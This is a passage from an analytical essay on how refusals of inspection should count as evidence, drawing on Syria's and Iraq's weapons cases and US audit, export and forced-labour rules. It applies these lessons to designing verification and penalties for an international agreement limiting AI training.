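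### Syria's declaration and its gaps

In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the next month. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Ships took the chemicals abroad in 2014, and the OPCW has since verified that all the declared chemicals and facilities were destroyed.

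The OPCW also set up a team to find out what Syria had left out of its declaration. The team compared the declaration with samples, documents and the answers of Syrian officials, and recorded an "issue" wherever they didn't match. The OPCW has reported 26 issues since 2014, of which seven are settled. One issue concerned a plant that Syria said had never made or filled chemical weapons. The OPCW insisted that Syria declare the agents produced or loaded there.

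By mid-2022 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times. The United Nations' *Syria's Declaration on Chemical Weapons Programme Remains Incomplete, Delegates Tell Security Council* (2022) quotes the American delegate as saying that Syria made these amendments only after the OPCW had pointed out discrepancies. Britain's delegate told the same meeting that several hundred tonnes of chemical agents were still unaccounted for.

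Syria used visas to slow the OPCW's team down. In April 2021 the OPCW began asking for dates for a 25th round of talks in Damascus, but Syria did not reply until August. In September it refused a visa to one expert, who had visited repeatedly over seven years. The OPCW answered that Syria had no right to choose its experts and called off the trip, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2021). By mid-2022 Syria was refusing to meet the team even in Beirut unless this person, its lead technical expert, stayed away. Syria also ignored visa requests for the officer who ran the OPCW's post in Damascus, so twice in 2021 the post had only support staff from a UN agency.

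The OPCW lost more than a year of visits because it refused to send the team without its best expert. It probably lost little evidence, because the weapons that later turned up were at places Syria had never declared. Giving in would have taught Syria that it could remove anyone who asked good questions.

Assad's government never shut OPCW inspectors out completely. According to the OPCW's September 2025 report, inspectors carried out an eleventh round of inspections at two of the government's research centres in November 2024, less than a month before it fell. Counting the visits Syria allowed would have made it look fairly cooperative.

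### Tracing attacks without visiting the sites

Chemical attacks continued in Syria after its declared stockpile was gone. In October 2017 a joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed Assad's government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia, Assad's ally, vetoed renewing the team's mandate the following month. OPCW members then voted 82 to 24 to create their own team, which would name those responsible. Syria refused to recognise it and denied its head, Santiago Oñate, a visa.

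The attribution team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the village of Ltamenah in March 2017. Its members could not visit the village, so they combined several kinds of evidence:

1. Metal fragments from the attack of 30 March matched the M4000, a Syrian aerial bomb.
2. Samples contained sarin along with hexamine, an additive that Syria's weapons makers used to neutralise acid, and other traces of the Syrian recipe.
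3. Witnesses, medical records and information on flights helped establish when the bomb fell and which aircraft dropped it.

In a passage quoted by al-bab (2020), a website on Arab politics, the team concluded that a Syrian Su-22 from Shayrat airbase had dropped an M4000 filled with sarin at about 6 a.m., affecting at least 60 people. Its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds", the same as in the UN inquiry on North Korea. As al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) explained, the finding meant that Syria had either kept some sarin in 2013 or made more since.

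Syria's handling of evidence from another attack shows why investigators need to keep their own records and samples. In April 2018 two chlorine cylinders fell on buildings in the town of Douma. Inspectors examined, photographed and sealed them that spring, then left them with the Syrian authorities. In July 2021 Syria reported that an attack on a military site had destroyed both. It had moved them there without permission and did not answer the OPCW's questions about this. The attribution team still had the earlier measurements, photographs and samples, so it was able to blame the government in January 2023.

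A chemical attack leaves fragments, residues and survivors, often in territory the government doesn't control. AI investigators would rarely have comparable evidence, because a forbidden training run leaves none outside the data centre unless somebody releases the model or sells access to it.

### What turned up after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government promised to cooperate. The OPCW had information on more than 100 places that might have been part of the weapons programme, besides the 26 Syria had declared. The new authorities said they didn't know what their predecessors had left out.

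Inspectors began visiting sites in March 2025. Samples they took at an undeclared site in April contained signs of nerve agents, and buried barrels they sampled in August held a chemical warfare agent. The largest find came in May 2026. A team found dozens of bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, at several undeclared places in the northern coastal and central areas, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

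Syria's mission to the OPCW gave the number as more than 70 and said the finds included ingredients for sarin. It also announced the arrest of 18 suspects (Security Council Report, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said some of the aerial bombs were of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun (United Nations, *UN / SYRIA CHEMICAL WEAPONS*). Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, also lists hexamine among the finds. His *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (2026) calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud.

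Outside investigators were right that Syria kept undeclared chemical weapons, and right about the kind of bomb. But they had not publicly identified the storage sites and could not say how many weapons there were. Some intelligence agencies may have known more. In the days after Assad fell, Israel bombed what it called Syria's remaining chemical weapons capabilities, which suggests it had a list of targets. The bombing may also have destroyed evidence.

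Seventy bombs and rockets are few enough to fit in a barn, and finding them took 17 months even with the Syrian government's help. By late January 2026, inspectors had visited only 15 suspected sites in ten months, according to the OPCW's report of that month. At that rate, 100 sites would take more than five years. Israeli air strikes on Damascus postponed one trip in July 2025, and the war with Iran forced the OPCW to withdraw its staff in March 2026. The OPCW asked to interview 23 people, but Syria could at first make only 11 available. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria had reported them.

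In August, OPCW teams verified that Syria had destroyed 42 of the bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*), and in November Syria destroyed a first chemical missile (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*). But Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts that the country will ever be able to make a completely accurate declaration (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

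A second suspicion about Assad's Syria has held up. Israel bombed a building near Deir ez-Zor in 2007, and Syria let IAEA inspectors visit the site once, in 2008, but refused to let them return. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor. The IAEA has now found that Assad's government failed to report nuclear material, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

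### Russia's objections

Russia has rejected the OPCW's findings on Syria both before and after Assad's fall. In 2022 its delegate called the attribution team's reports "an illegitimate product of an illegitimate structure". In 2025 Russia dismissed the signs of nerve agents found that April as unfounded and said they served to blame the former authorities (United Nations' *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence*). After the discovery of the munitions, its delegate complained that the OPCW was rushing to assign blame without an adequate investigation and said it had compromised itself long ago (United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*).

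Part of the dispute is legal. Russia argues that the Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't empower the OPCW to name culprits and that a majority vote could not add this power. Supporters reply that a body charged with enforcing a ban may investigate who broke it. An AI agreement could avoid this argument by stating in the treaty text that its inspectorate may name violators.

Russia's criticism of the evidence deserves more attention, because investigators who can't visit a site depend on samples that other people collect. In Syria these people often belonged to rescue groups in rebel areas, and someone could have tampered with a sample before the OPCW received it. At Khan Shaykhun, however, the Syrian government handed over its own samples, and they also contained sarin. An AI inspectorate that received leaked training logs would face the same doubts about who had handled them, and should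 look for a second copy from a source with different interests.

The chain of custody for the 2026 finds is also uncertain. Many sites were unguarded after Assad's army collapsed, and the new government has a strong motive to blame him. But Assad's forces had held most of the coast throughout the war, and OPCW inspectors took part in the search. In the UN's summary of the June meeting, Russia's delegate offered no other explanation for the bombs. The evidence that Assad's government kept undeclared weapons is now very strong, even if investigators never trace each weapon's history.

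### Iraq's missing bombs

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under supervision. Iraq declared part of what it had. That summer it secretly destroyed much of the rest without keeping proper records. For four years it denied having put biological agents into weapons. It admitted this only after Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of President Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995.

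Iraqi officials kept inspectors waiting at gates while other officials moved files. Iraq expelled the American inspectors in 1997 and ended cooperation in 1998. The UN withdrew its inspectors that December, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and none returned for almost four years.

One document shows how a gap in the records grew into an accusation. In July 1998 an inspector at Iraq's air force headquarters found a list of the chemical bombs used against Iran in the 1980s, and officials took it away from her. When Iraq finally handed it over in late 2002, it recorded about 13,000 bombs dropped between 1983 and 1988. Iraq had told inspectors 19,500. That left

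19,500 − 13,000 = 6,500 bombs

without an explanation, and they would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, told the Security Council in January 2003 that this quantity was unaccounted for, which did not mean that it existed. Western leaders often spoke as if it did.

American intelligence agencies had already gone further, stating in their joint estimate of October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and putting its chemical stock at between 100 and 500 tonnes. They had little fresh evidence from inside the country, but Iraq's long record of lying made an innocent explanation hard to believe.

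Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites in less than four months. Iraq usually let them in promptly. They found some empty chemical warheads, and missiles that flew farther than the UN allowed, but no stockpile. Blix later said that tips from intelligence agencies had led to relevant finds at only three sites, none of which had weapons of mass destruction. On 7 March 2003, 13 days before the invasion began, the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

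The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the occupied country and questioned captured officials. Its main report, in September 2004, found no stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed production, and its nuclear programme had ended the same year. The New York Times reported in 2014 that American and Iraqi troops had found about 5,000 old chemical shells, warheads and bombs between 2004 and 2011. These dated from before 1991, and many had corroded. They injured soldiers who handled them but were not the active arsenal that governments had described.

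Kamel told UN inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons. Western governments often cited his defection as proof that Iraq hid things, but paid much less attention to this statement, which was largely right. His case supports interviewing people who have left the country, provided that governments also take reports of compliance seriously.

### Why an almost disarmed state stayed ambiguous

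According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam gave up his weapons so that the UN would lift its sanctions, and he hoped to rebuild some of the programmes later. But he also wanted Iran, which Iraq had fought for eight years, to believe that he still had the weapons. After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that he had feared Iran discovering Iraq's weakness more than he had feared the American response to his refusals.

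Saddam also worried about his own safety. Some of the sites inspectors wanted to see belonged to the services that guarded him, and American intelligence had used the inspections for eavesdropping. He kept the truth from many of his own commanders, who were surprised to learn shortly before the war that Iraq had no such weapons. If a foreign spy had recruited one of them before then, the commander would have sincerely but wrongly reported that the weapons existed.

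Much of this account comes from prisoners, including Saddam, who had reasons to present his choices as strategy. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), which draws on Iraqi records, describes more confusion than calculation. Iraq's leaders came to want cooperation, but officials who had hidden things feared punishment if they produced them. The leaders also feared that inspectors would treat each new admission as proof that Iraq was still lying. The two accounts may describe different people in the same government. On either account, Iraq behaved much like a state hiding a stockpile, though it had none.

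When Iraq did try to remove traces of forbidden weapons, it looked guilty. In February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell played the Security Council a recording in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. Powell presented the order as concealment. An American military study of captured documents later concluded that the officers had probably been trying to make sure nothing forbidden remained.

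An AI company could get into a similar position without breaking a rule. Suppose it bought 100,000 chips over five years, and inspectors can find only 95,000. The other 5,000 may have failed and gone to a scrap dealer who gave no receipt, or may be running in a hidden building. To prevent this, an AI agreement should require owners to record each chip's serial number when they retire it and to keep the chip until an inspector has seen it destroyed. It should also let every party correct its first declaration without penalty for a year, so that officials who hid something at the start have a safe way to admit it.

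### How much a refusal should count

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how strong an adverse inference a refusal justifies. Let *p* be the probability of a violation before the refusal, *a* the share of violators that refuse, and *b* the share of compliant states that refuse. After a refusal, the probability of a violation is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

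Suppose that before the refusal the chance of a violation is 20 percent, that 70 percent of violators refuse access, and that 30 percent of compliant states do too. The result is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 37 percent

The refusal almost doubles the probability that the host is breaking the agreement, but the host is still more likely to be keeping it. A refusal would raise that probability from 20 percent to more than 50 only if refusals were over four times as common among violators as among compliant states. Here they are only 2.3 times as common.

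Managed access can change this. Suppose that shrouded equipment and restricted questions remove most of the honest reasons for refusing, so that only 5 percent of compliant states still do. The same refusal then raises the probability to

0.14 / (0.14 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.14 / 0.18 ≈ 78 percent

The inspectorate's offer has made an innocent explanation for the refusal much less plausible, even though the inspectorate has learned nothing new about the site. The table shows how the result depends on who refuses, with a starting probability of 20 percent in every case.

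| Situation | Violators that refuse | Compliant states that refuse | Chance of a violation after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access demanded | 70% | 30% | 37% |
| Managed access offered | 70% | 5% | 78% |
| Managed access offered, but most violators accept it | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| Full access demanded of a state under attack | 70% | 60% | 23% |

Managed access can be too lenient. If the agreed limits let a violator hide what it is doing, it will accept the visit, and refusals will become rare among violators too. Inspectors would then issue a clean report on a site that was in violation, as auditors did in Xinjiang. When a state is under attack, as Iran has been, a refusal is almost no evidence of cheating, because a compliant state would probably refuse too.

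These percentages are all invented for illustration. Nobody can measure how often violators and compliant states refuse inspections, because the truth rarely comes out, and Syria and Iraq are not a random sample. In a third case, North Korea refused an IAEA request in 1993 to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Three cases are still too few to estimate a rate. But governments can write down their assumptions before a dispute starts, which makes it harder to adjust them later to get the answer they want.

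Bayes' rule also helps explain two mistakes over Iraq. One was to count refusals with a common cause as separate pieces of evidence. Iraq obstructed inspectors dozens of times, for a few underlying reasons. If five refusals were independent and each was as strong as the first example, together they would raise the probability from 20 percent to about 95. But if all five came from one standing order to keep foreigners away from the president's guards, the last four would add almost nothing, and the probability would stay close to 37 percent.

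Governments also gave too little weight to the inspections that found nothing. Imagine a government that was 90 percent sure of Iraq's weapons in November 2002, and suppose that the winter's inspections had a 70 percent chance of finding them if they existed. After four months without a find, its confidence should have fallen to

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1) ≈ 73 percent

More searches of the same quality would have brought the probability that Iraq had banned weapons below half. The US and British governments didn't wait for them, and they tended to explain each empty site as a sign of good hiding. If finding weapons would have counted as proof that Iraq had them, a serious search that found none must count as some evidence that it didn't.

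Western governments also had much better evidence about Syria than about Iraq. Sarin had killed people in Syria after the country's declared stock was gone, and chemical evidence pointed to Syrian production. Nothing comparable had happened in Iraq since 1991. An AI inspectorate whose only evidence is a refusal is closer to the Iraqi case. It should look for independent signs, such as a missing batch of chips or an unexplained building with heavy cooling, before concluding that the host has cheated.

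### When openness endangers a compliant state

How many compliant states refuse inspection depends on how much it would harm them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the harm is often to their security. An agreement has to make a state's weapons visible enough for a rival to trust that it is complying, but the same information can show the rival where the state is weak or which targets to bomb. For each kind of weapon, there is a minimum the rival needs to see and a maximum the state can safely show. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no level of inspection satisfies both sides, and even a state that would gladly keep the agreement turns it down.

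Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the arms races between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Together these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Their argument explains why so many governments that could have saved money by disarming together did not. It is less useful for judging a particular refusal, because a cheating state can cite national security as easily as an honest one.

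Managed access can test a host's stated reason for refusing inspection. Suppose a host keeps inspectors out of a data centre, saying that one hall does military work. The inspectorate could offer to count the racks while they are covered, have a trusted cluster repeat a few segments of declared training, and report only whether the results match. A host worried about the military hall should accept or propose an equally strong check. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires a state that withholds full access during a challenge inspection to make every reasonable effort to show its compliance by other means. No state has requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well the rule would work in a real dispute.

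The inspecting side can abuse such a test by demanding more than it needs and then presenting the refusal as evidence. Negotiators should therefore agree in advance on the limited procedures for each type of site and rehearse them at real data centres. If the host then refused a procedure it had helped design and had already tried, the refusal would be strong evidence. Whether it should also trigger a penalty is a separate question.

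Managed access could not have solved Iraq's problem. Covers and restricted questions protect secrets unrelated to the agreement, such as where a president sleeps, but Saddam was also hiding that he had complied. The UN allowed Iraq no chemical weapons, so Iran would have learned from a clean report that Iraq had none, however unintrusive the inspections were.

Certifying compliance with a limit on AI training would reveal less, because the limit is above zero. If inspectors certify that a country has run no training above 10^25 operations without permission, its rivals don't learn whether it came close to that limit or barely has working chips. A government that is behind in AI and would prefer to hide it could accept such a certificate. It would have much more to fear from an agreement that published every party's chip count, which is another reason for the inspectorate to keep such details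 confidential.

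## Fixing the consequences of refusal in advance

Governments can penalise a refusal of access without deciding what it proves. In many countries a driver who refuses a breath test loses their licence whether or not they had been drinking. An AI agreement could likewise set an automatic consequence, a penalty that follows a refusal with no further vote or accusation. Most arms agreements leave the response to governments, which have to accuse the host and then outvote its supporters. Since 2020 the United States has written several rules that work more like the breath-test rule, and two of them helped American inspectors get into places that China had kept closed.

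### Inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies

Companies that sell shares in the United States need audited accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American regulator, inspects the auditors. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but China had always obstructed its inspections on the mainland and in Hong Kong.

The U.S. *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (2020) set a penalty in advance for blocking inspections. If a foreign government prevents the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) from inspecting a company's auditor for three years in a row, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) "shall prohibit" trading in the company's shares. The SEC has no choice, but the PCAOB must still judge each year whether it had full access. China has no vote on that judgement and no ally on the board.

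The PCAOB made its first findings against China in December 2021, so the trading bans would have begun in 2024. In early April 2022 China's securities regulator dropped a long-standing requirement that Chinese agencies should mainly conduct the on-site inspections, according to IFLR's *PCAOB audit requirements for US-listed Chinese companies*. That August it signed an agreement with the Americans. The PCAOB (2022) set three tests of full access:

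1. It alone chooses the firms, audits and suspected violations to examine, without consulting Chinese authorities.
2. Its inspectors see complete working papers and can keep what they need.
3. It can interview, and take testimony from, everyone involved in the audits.

More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They chose kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. They demanded documents in two batches, one of them halfway through, to see whether China would meet the deadlines, and it met both. Enoch Yiu of the South China Morning Post reported that China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection, and that about 170 companies had faced delisting. The PCAOB withdrew its findings in December. The following May it reported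 serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, which suggests that China had not shown it only the best files.

Two weeks before the inspection agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure probably made the agreement easier for Beijing to sign. A host could do the same under an AI agreement by keeping its most sensitive data centres out of whatever trade the penalty would cut off.

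Congress shortened the three years to two in December 2022, as the SEC's *Staff Statement on the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* explains. The PCAOB can reconsider its finding at any time. Its inspectors returned to Hong Kong in 2023 to review about a dozen companies, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

The quality of the access is now in dispute. Roland (2026), in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, reported that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had promised to look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. Atkins told senators in February that whether the access is "robust" will be one of the new board's main concerns, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). In October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai, the first visit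 to the mainland by a head of the board, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reported that he also met China's chief securities regulator and a vice-minister of finance. So despite doubts about its quality, the access has lasted four years, through a trade war.

### Checks on exported chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, makes end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that an exported item is where the buyer said it would be and is being used as declared. The bureau needs the commerce ministry's cooperation to make these visits in China. It puts buyers it cannot check on its Unverified List, which makes exporting to them more cumbersome. The Entity List is more severe, because exporters need a licence to supply anyone on it and may not get one.

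In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security linked its Unverified List to its Entity List with a timetable, described in Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. If nobody has completed a check within 60 days of a request, the buyer goes on the Unverified List. If the host government is still preventing the check 60 days later, the bureau starts the process of moving the buyer to the Entity List. The bureau's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) made a host's "sustained lack of cooperation" sufficient grounds for that move, even if the buyer has done nothing wrong. The same rule added 31 Chinese companies and institutions to the Unverified List, including the memory chip maker Yangtze Memory, and removed nine that the bureau had checked.

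The last step, putting a buyer on the Entity List, still requires a majority vote by a committee drawn from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury. But all the committee's members work for one government, so the host has no ally among them who could block the decision.

By early December, Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, was describing a "change in attitude" at China's commerce ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). A law firm's note, *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*, records that the bureau removed 27 more names from the Unverified List that month after checking them. Russia did not cooperate, and the bureau moved nine Russian buyers to the Entity List. The same rule applied to both countries, but China still wanted American technology, while Russia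 had already lost access to most of it after invading Ukraine.

Checks on goods already delivered to China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in the 2022 fiscal year to 238 in 2023, then fell to 174 in 2024, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The new rule came a week into the 2023 fiscal year, so the timing is consistent with the rule having caused the increase, though some of it may have been a backlog from the pandemic. The 174 checks covered about 0.01 percent of 1.8 million exports. That total appears to include ordinary goods, so the share of sensitive exports checked must be higher, but few buyers can expect a visit.

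The bureau also neglected its own procedures. Of the 642 checks it selected for China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still listed as open, and nobody had carried out 23 of those. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with a bad result, staff had not put the buyer on an internal watch list. A separate audit of exports to Russia and Belarus by the Office of Inspector General (2026) found that staff did not always take the required steps after a failed check. The 60-day period starts with a request, so if officials forget to request a visit, no penalty can follow.

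A government can also soften the penalty after imposing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* criticizes the Biden administration for granting more than 2,100 licences to companies on the Entity List, most of them for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. The bureau granted only 16 new licences in the last three quarters of 2025. It completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year.

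### Presuming forced labour in Xinjiang

By 2021 no credible auditor could say whether a factory in Xinjiang used forced labour. Congress responded by shifting the burden of proof to importers. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which took effect in June 2022, American customs officers presume that forced labour was used in any goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by listed companies elsewhere in China. An importer can overcome the presumption only with "clear and convincing evidence".

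The law needs no deadline, because officers apply it whenever a shipment arrives. By mid-2025 they had stopped more than 16,000 shipments. Most importers who got their goods released had shown that the goods had no connection with Xinjiang, which is easier than proving that a factory there is free of forced labor.

China has not responded by opening Xinjiang to independent labour audits. Few of its leaders would give up control of the region to recover some lost exports, and China would gain little under the law by granting access, since suppliers would still have to prove their case for each shipment. But the presumption still works as a way to keep suspect goods out of American shops without China's help.

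### When someone has to accuse or vote

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if 31 of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. Yet no member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997.

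An accuser has to name a site, which may expose a spy, and looks foolish if inspectors find nothing there. The accused can also demand an inspection in return. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states don't use challenge inspections against a violator with a great power behind it. That fits Syria, which had Russia's protection. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, four years after the sarin attacks at Ltamenah, but Syria went on hiding its weapons.

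From 2009, a UN panel of experts investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea. It could not enter the country, and its reports led to a penalty only if the Security Council agreed on one. The Council also had to renew the panel every year. The panel was investigating Russia's purchases of North Korean weapons when Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted for renewal and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

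The sanctions themselves survived because they have no end date. Lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto. When a resolution is vetoed, the default takes effect, so an AI inspectorate's mandate should continue unless its members vote to end it.

In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN to replace the panel. Its first report, in May 2025, described military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Russia calls the team illegitimate but cannot close it. The team can keep publishing evidence, though it has no more power than the panel had to make anyone act on it.

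The Security Council's 2015 resolution endorsing the Iran nuclear deal reversed the effect of the veto. Any party to the deal could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

Britain, France and Germany started the 30 days on 28 August 2025. They offered a delay of up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran signed the Cairo understanding with the IAEA, but the three governments did not think it was enough. On 19 September only four of the 15 Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned just over a week later.

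The mechanism for restoring UN sanctions worked legally as its drafters intended, but it did not bring inspectors back to the bombed sites. Davenport reported that by mid-November Iran had done nothing to carry out the Cairo understanding. American sanctions were already keeping away most of Iran's trading partners, so UN sanctions added less pressure than they would have in 2015. Iran also still feared that inspections would help its attackers.

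Iran, Russia and China also deny that the sanctions came back. They argue that the three European governments had broken their own promises under the deal and skipped its dispute procedure, so they had no right to report Iran. A similar dispute arose in 2020, when the United States tried to bring the sanctions back two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members said it no longer could. Other governments can always point to something the accuser has done, so an AI agreement could avoid this argument by having the head of the inspectorate certify a refusal.

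The power to restore the sanctions was also due to lapse on 18 October 2025, so the Europeans had to use it within months of the bombing or lose it.

### Why some threats brought inspectors in

| Rule | What sets off the penalty | Deadline | What the host could lose | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit law | The regulator's yearly finding | Three years, later two | American investors | Granted in 2022, quality now disputed |
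| Chip-export rule | A blocked check, then a vote by US officials | 60 days, then 60 more | American technology | More checks in China, none for the nine Russian buyers |
| Xinjiang import law | The origin of the goods | None | American customers | No change |
| Challenge inspection | A member's accusation, then further votes | Days for the visit, none for a penalty | Nothing fixed in advance | Never requested |
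| North Korea panel | A Security Council vote | None | Trade, under further sanctions | Never granted |
| Return of sanctions on Iran | Notice from a party to the deal | 30 days | Trade, much of it already lost | Refused where it mattered most |

In both successes, China wanted something the United States controlled. It also had a clear way to end the threat, because companies stayed on the stock exchange, or came off the Unverified List, once inspectors had done their work. Iran also had a way to end the threat, but less reason to use it. Over Xinjiang, China faced a real penalty but had no obvious way to end it by granting access.

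The evidence that the deadline has to be short is weaker. China began to make concessions on audits less than four months after the first finding and about two years before any trading ban. Chinese shares in New York had already fallen sharply in March 2022, when the SEC named the first companies at risk. A distant deadline can therefore work if investors expect it to be enforced. Six cases are too few to separate the effects of the three conditions. The two successes also concerned company accounts and industrial goods, which China guards less closely than it would a frontier AI project.

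A simple comparison shows why the veto matters so much. Let *p* be the chance that the penalty actually arrives, *V* its cost to the host, and *C* the cost of admitting inspectors. The host does better by admitting them if

*pV* > *C*

If *C* is 30 and *V* is 100, the host should give way once *p* exceeds 30 percent. If a friendly veto reduces *p* to 5 percent, the penalty *V* would have to exceed 600 for the host to give way. Managed access also helps by lowering *C*.

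### What an AI agreement could withhold

Advanced chips are the obvious thing for the United States to withhold if China refuses an inspection. In January 2026 it began reviewing exports of some of these chips to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, so it now has sales it could stop. If Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act's ban on Blackwell-class chips, the United States could no longer threaten to stop sales of those chips. China's growing chip production also weakens the threat each year.

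An export ban also leaves the host with the chips it already has. Suppose it owns 500,000 and planned to buy another 250,000 over the next year. After a year without imports, it would still have two-thirds of the chips it wanted, or 100 times the 5,000 in the earlier example of a large training run. Chips that stop working without renewed permission would restrict the host much sooner, if hosts were willing to buy them.

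It is harder to identify what other countries could withhold from the United States. Its AI companies depend on factories in Taiwan, memory chips from South Korea and machines from the Netherlands, but all three countries rely on American military protection. China could withhold rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. It would then be punishing a refusal that only it had declared, unless the inspectorate certified the refusal first.

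Negotiators might do better to create a benefit that both countries would not want to lose. Daley suggests starting with the milder step of more intensive inspection, then suspending access to each other's markets. The agreement could also take away a party's right to approval for training runs above the limit if it shut out inspectors. If it kept refusing, the other parties would no longer have to respect the limit themselves. A host couldn't avoid that last penalty by making its own chips, and the penalty would hurt most if the host had joined because it feared its rivals' AI. But it would also end the restraint that the agreement exists to provide, so it should be a last resort.

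### Deadlines and the way back

The American deadlines are far too long for AI. Two periods of 60 days would give a host with 5,000 chips time for two large training runs, and three years would allow almost 19. Even two weeks would be too long for a host with 50,000 chips, which could finish a run in under six days. As Daley points out, a warning about a forbidden run comes too late if someone has already trained and copied the model. The penalty must therefore be severe enough to deter the host from refusing.

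If the penalty ends when access returns, a host could bar inspectors, train the forbidden model, and readmit the inspectors just before the deadline. To prevent this, the agreement could split the penalty in two. Trade restrictions would end as soon as the inspectorate certified that it had full access again. The second part, borrowed from the Xinjiang law, would remain, and the inspectorate would presume that every chip it could not observe had been training a model at full speed. A host with 5,000 chips that kept inspectors out for two months would have one large training run deducted from its future training allowance. It could recover some of that by producing sealed logs that showed other work.

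The first part has to end without a further political decision. Under the American chip rule, the committee can add a buyer to the Entity List by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove it. A single department can therefore keep the penalty in place after the host complies, and a host that expects this has less reason to comply.

### False alarms and partial refusals

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual patterns of computing to trigger inspections automatically, so that nobody has to make an accusation. Suppose that a monitoring system examines 200 data centres every day and wrongly flags each one 0.1 percent of the time. It will produce

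200 × 365 × 0.001 = 73

false alarms a year. Nobody could accept 73 undeserved penalties, but 73 extra inspections would be tolerable, and would help to disguise the few that came from a whistleblower's tip. The alarm should lead only to a visit, and the penalty should follow only if the host refuses the visit.

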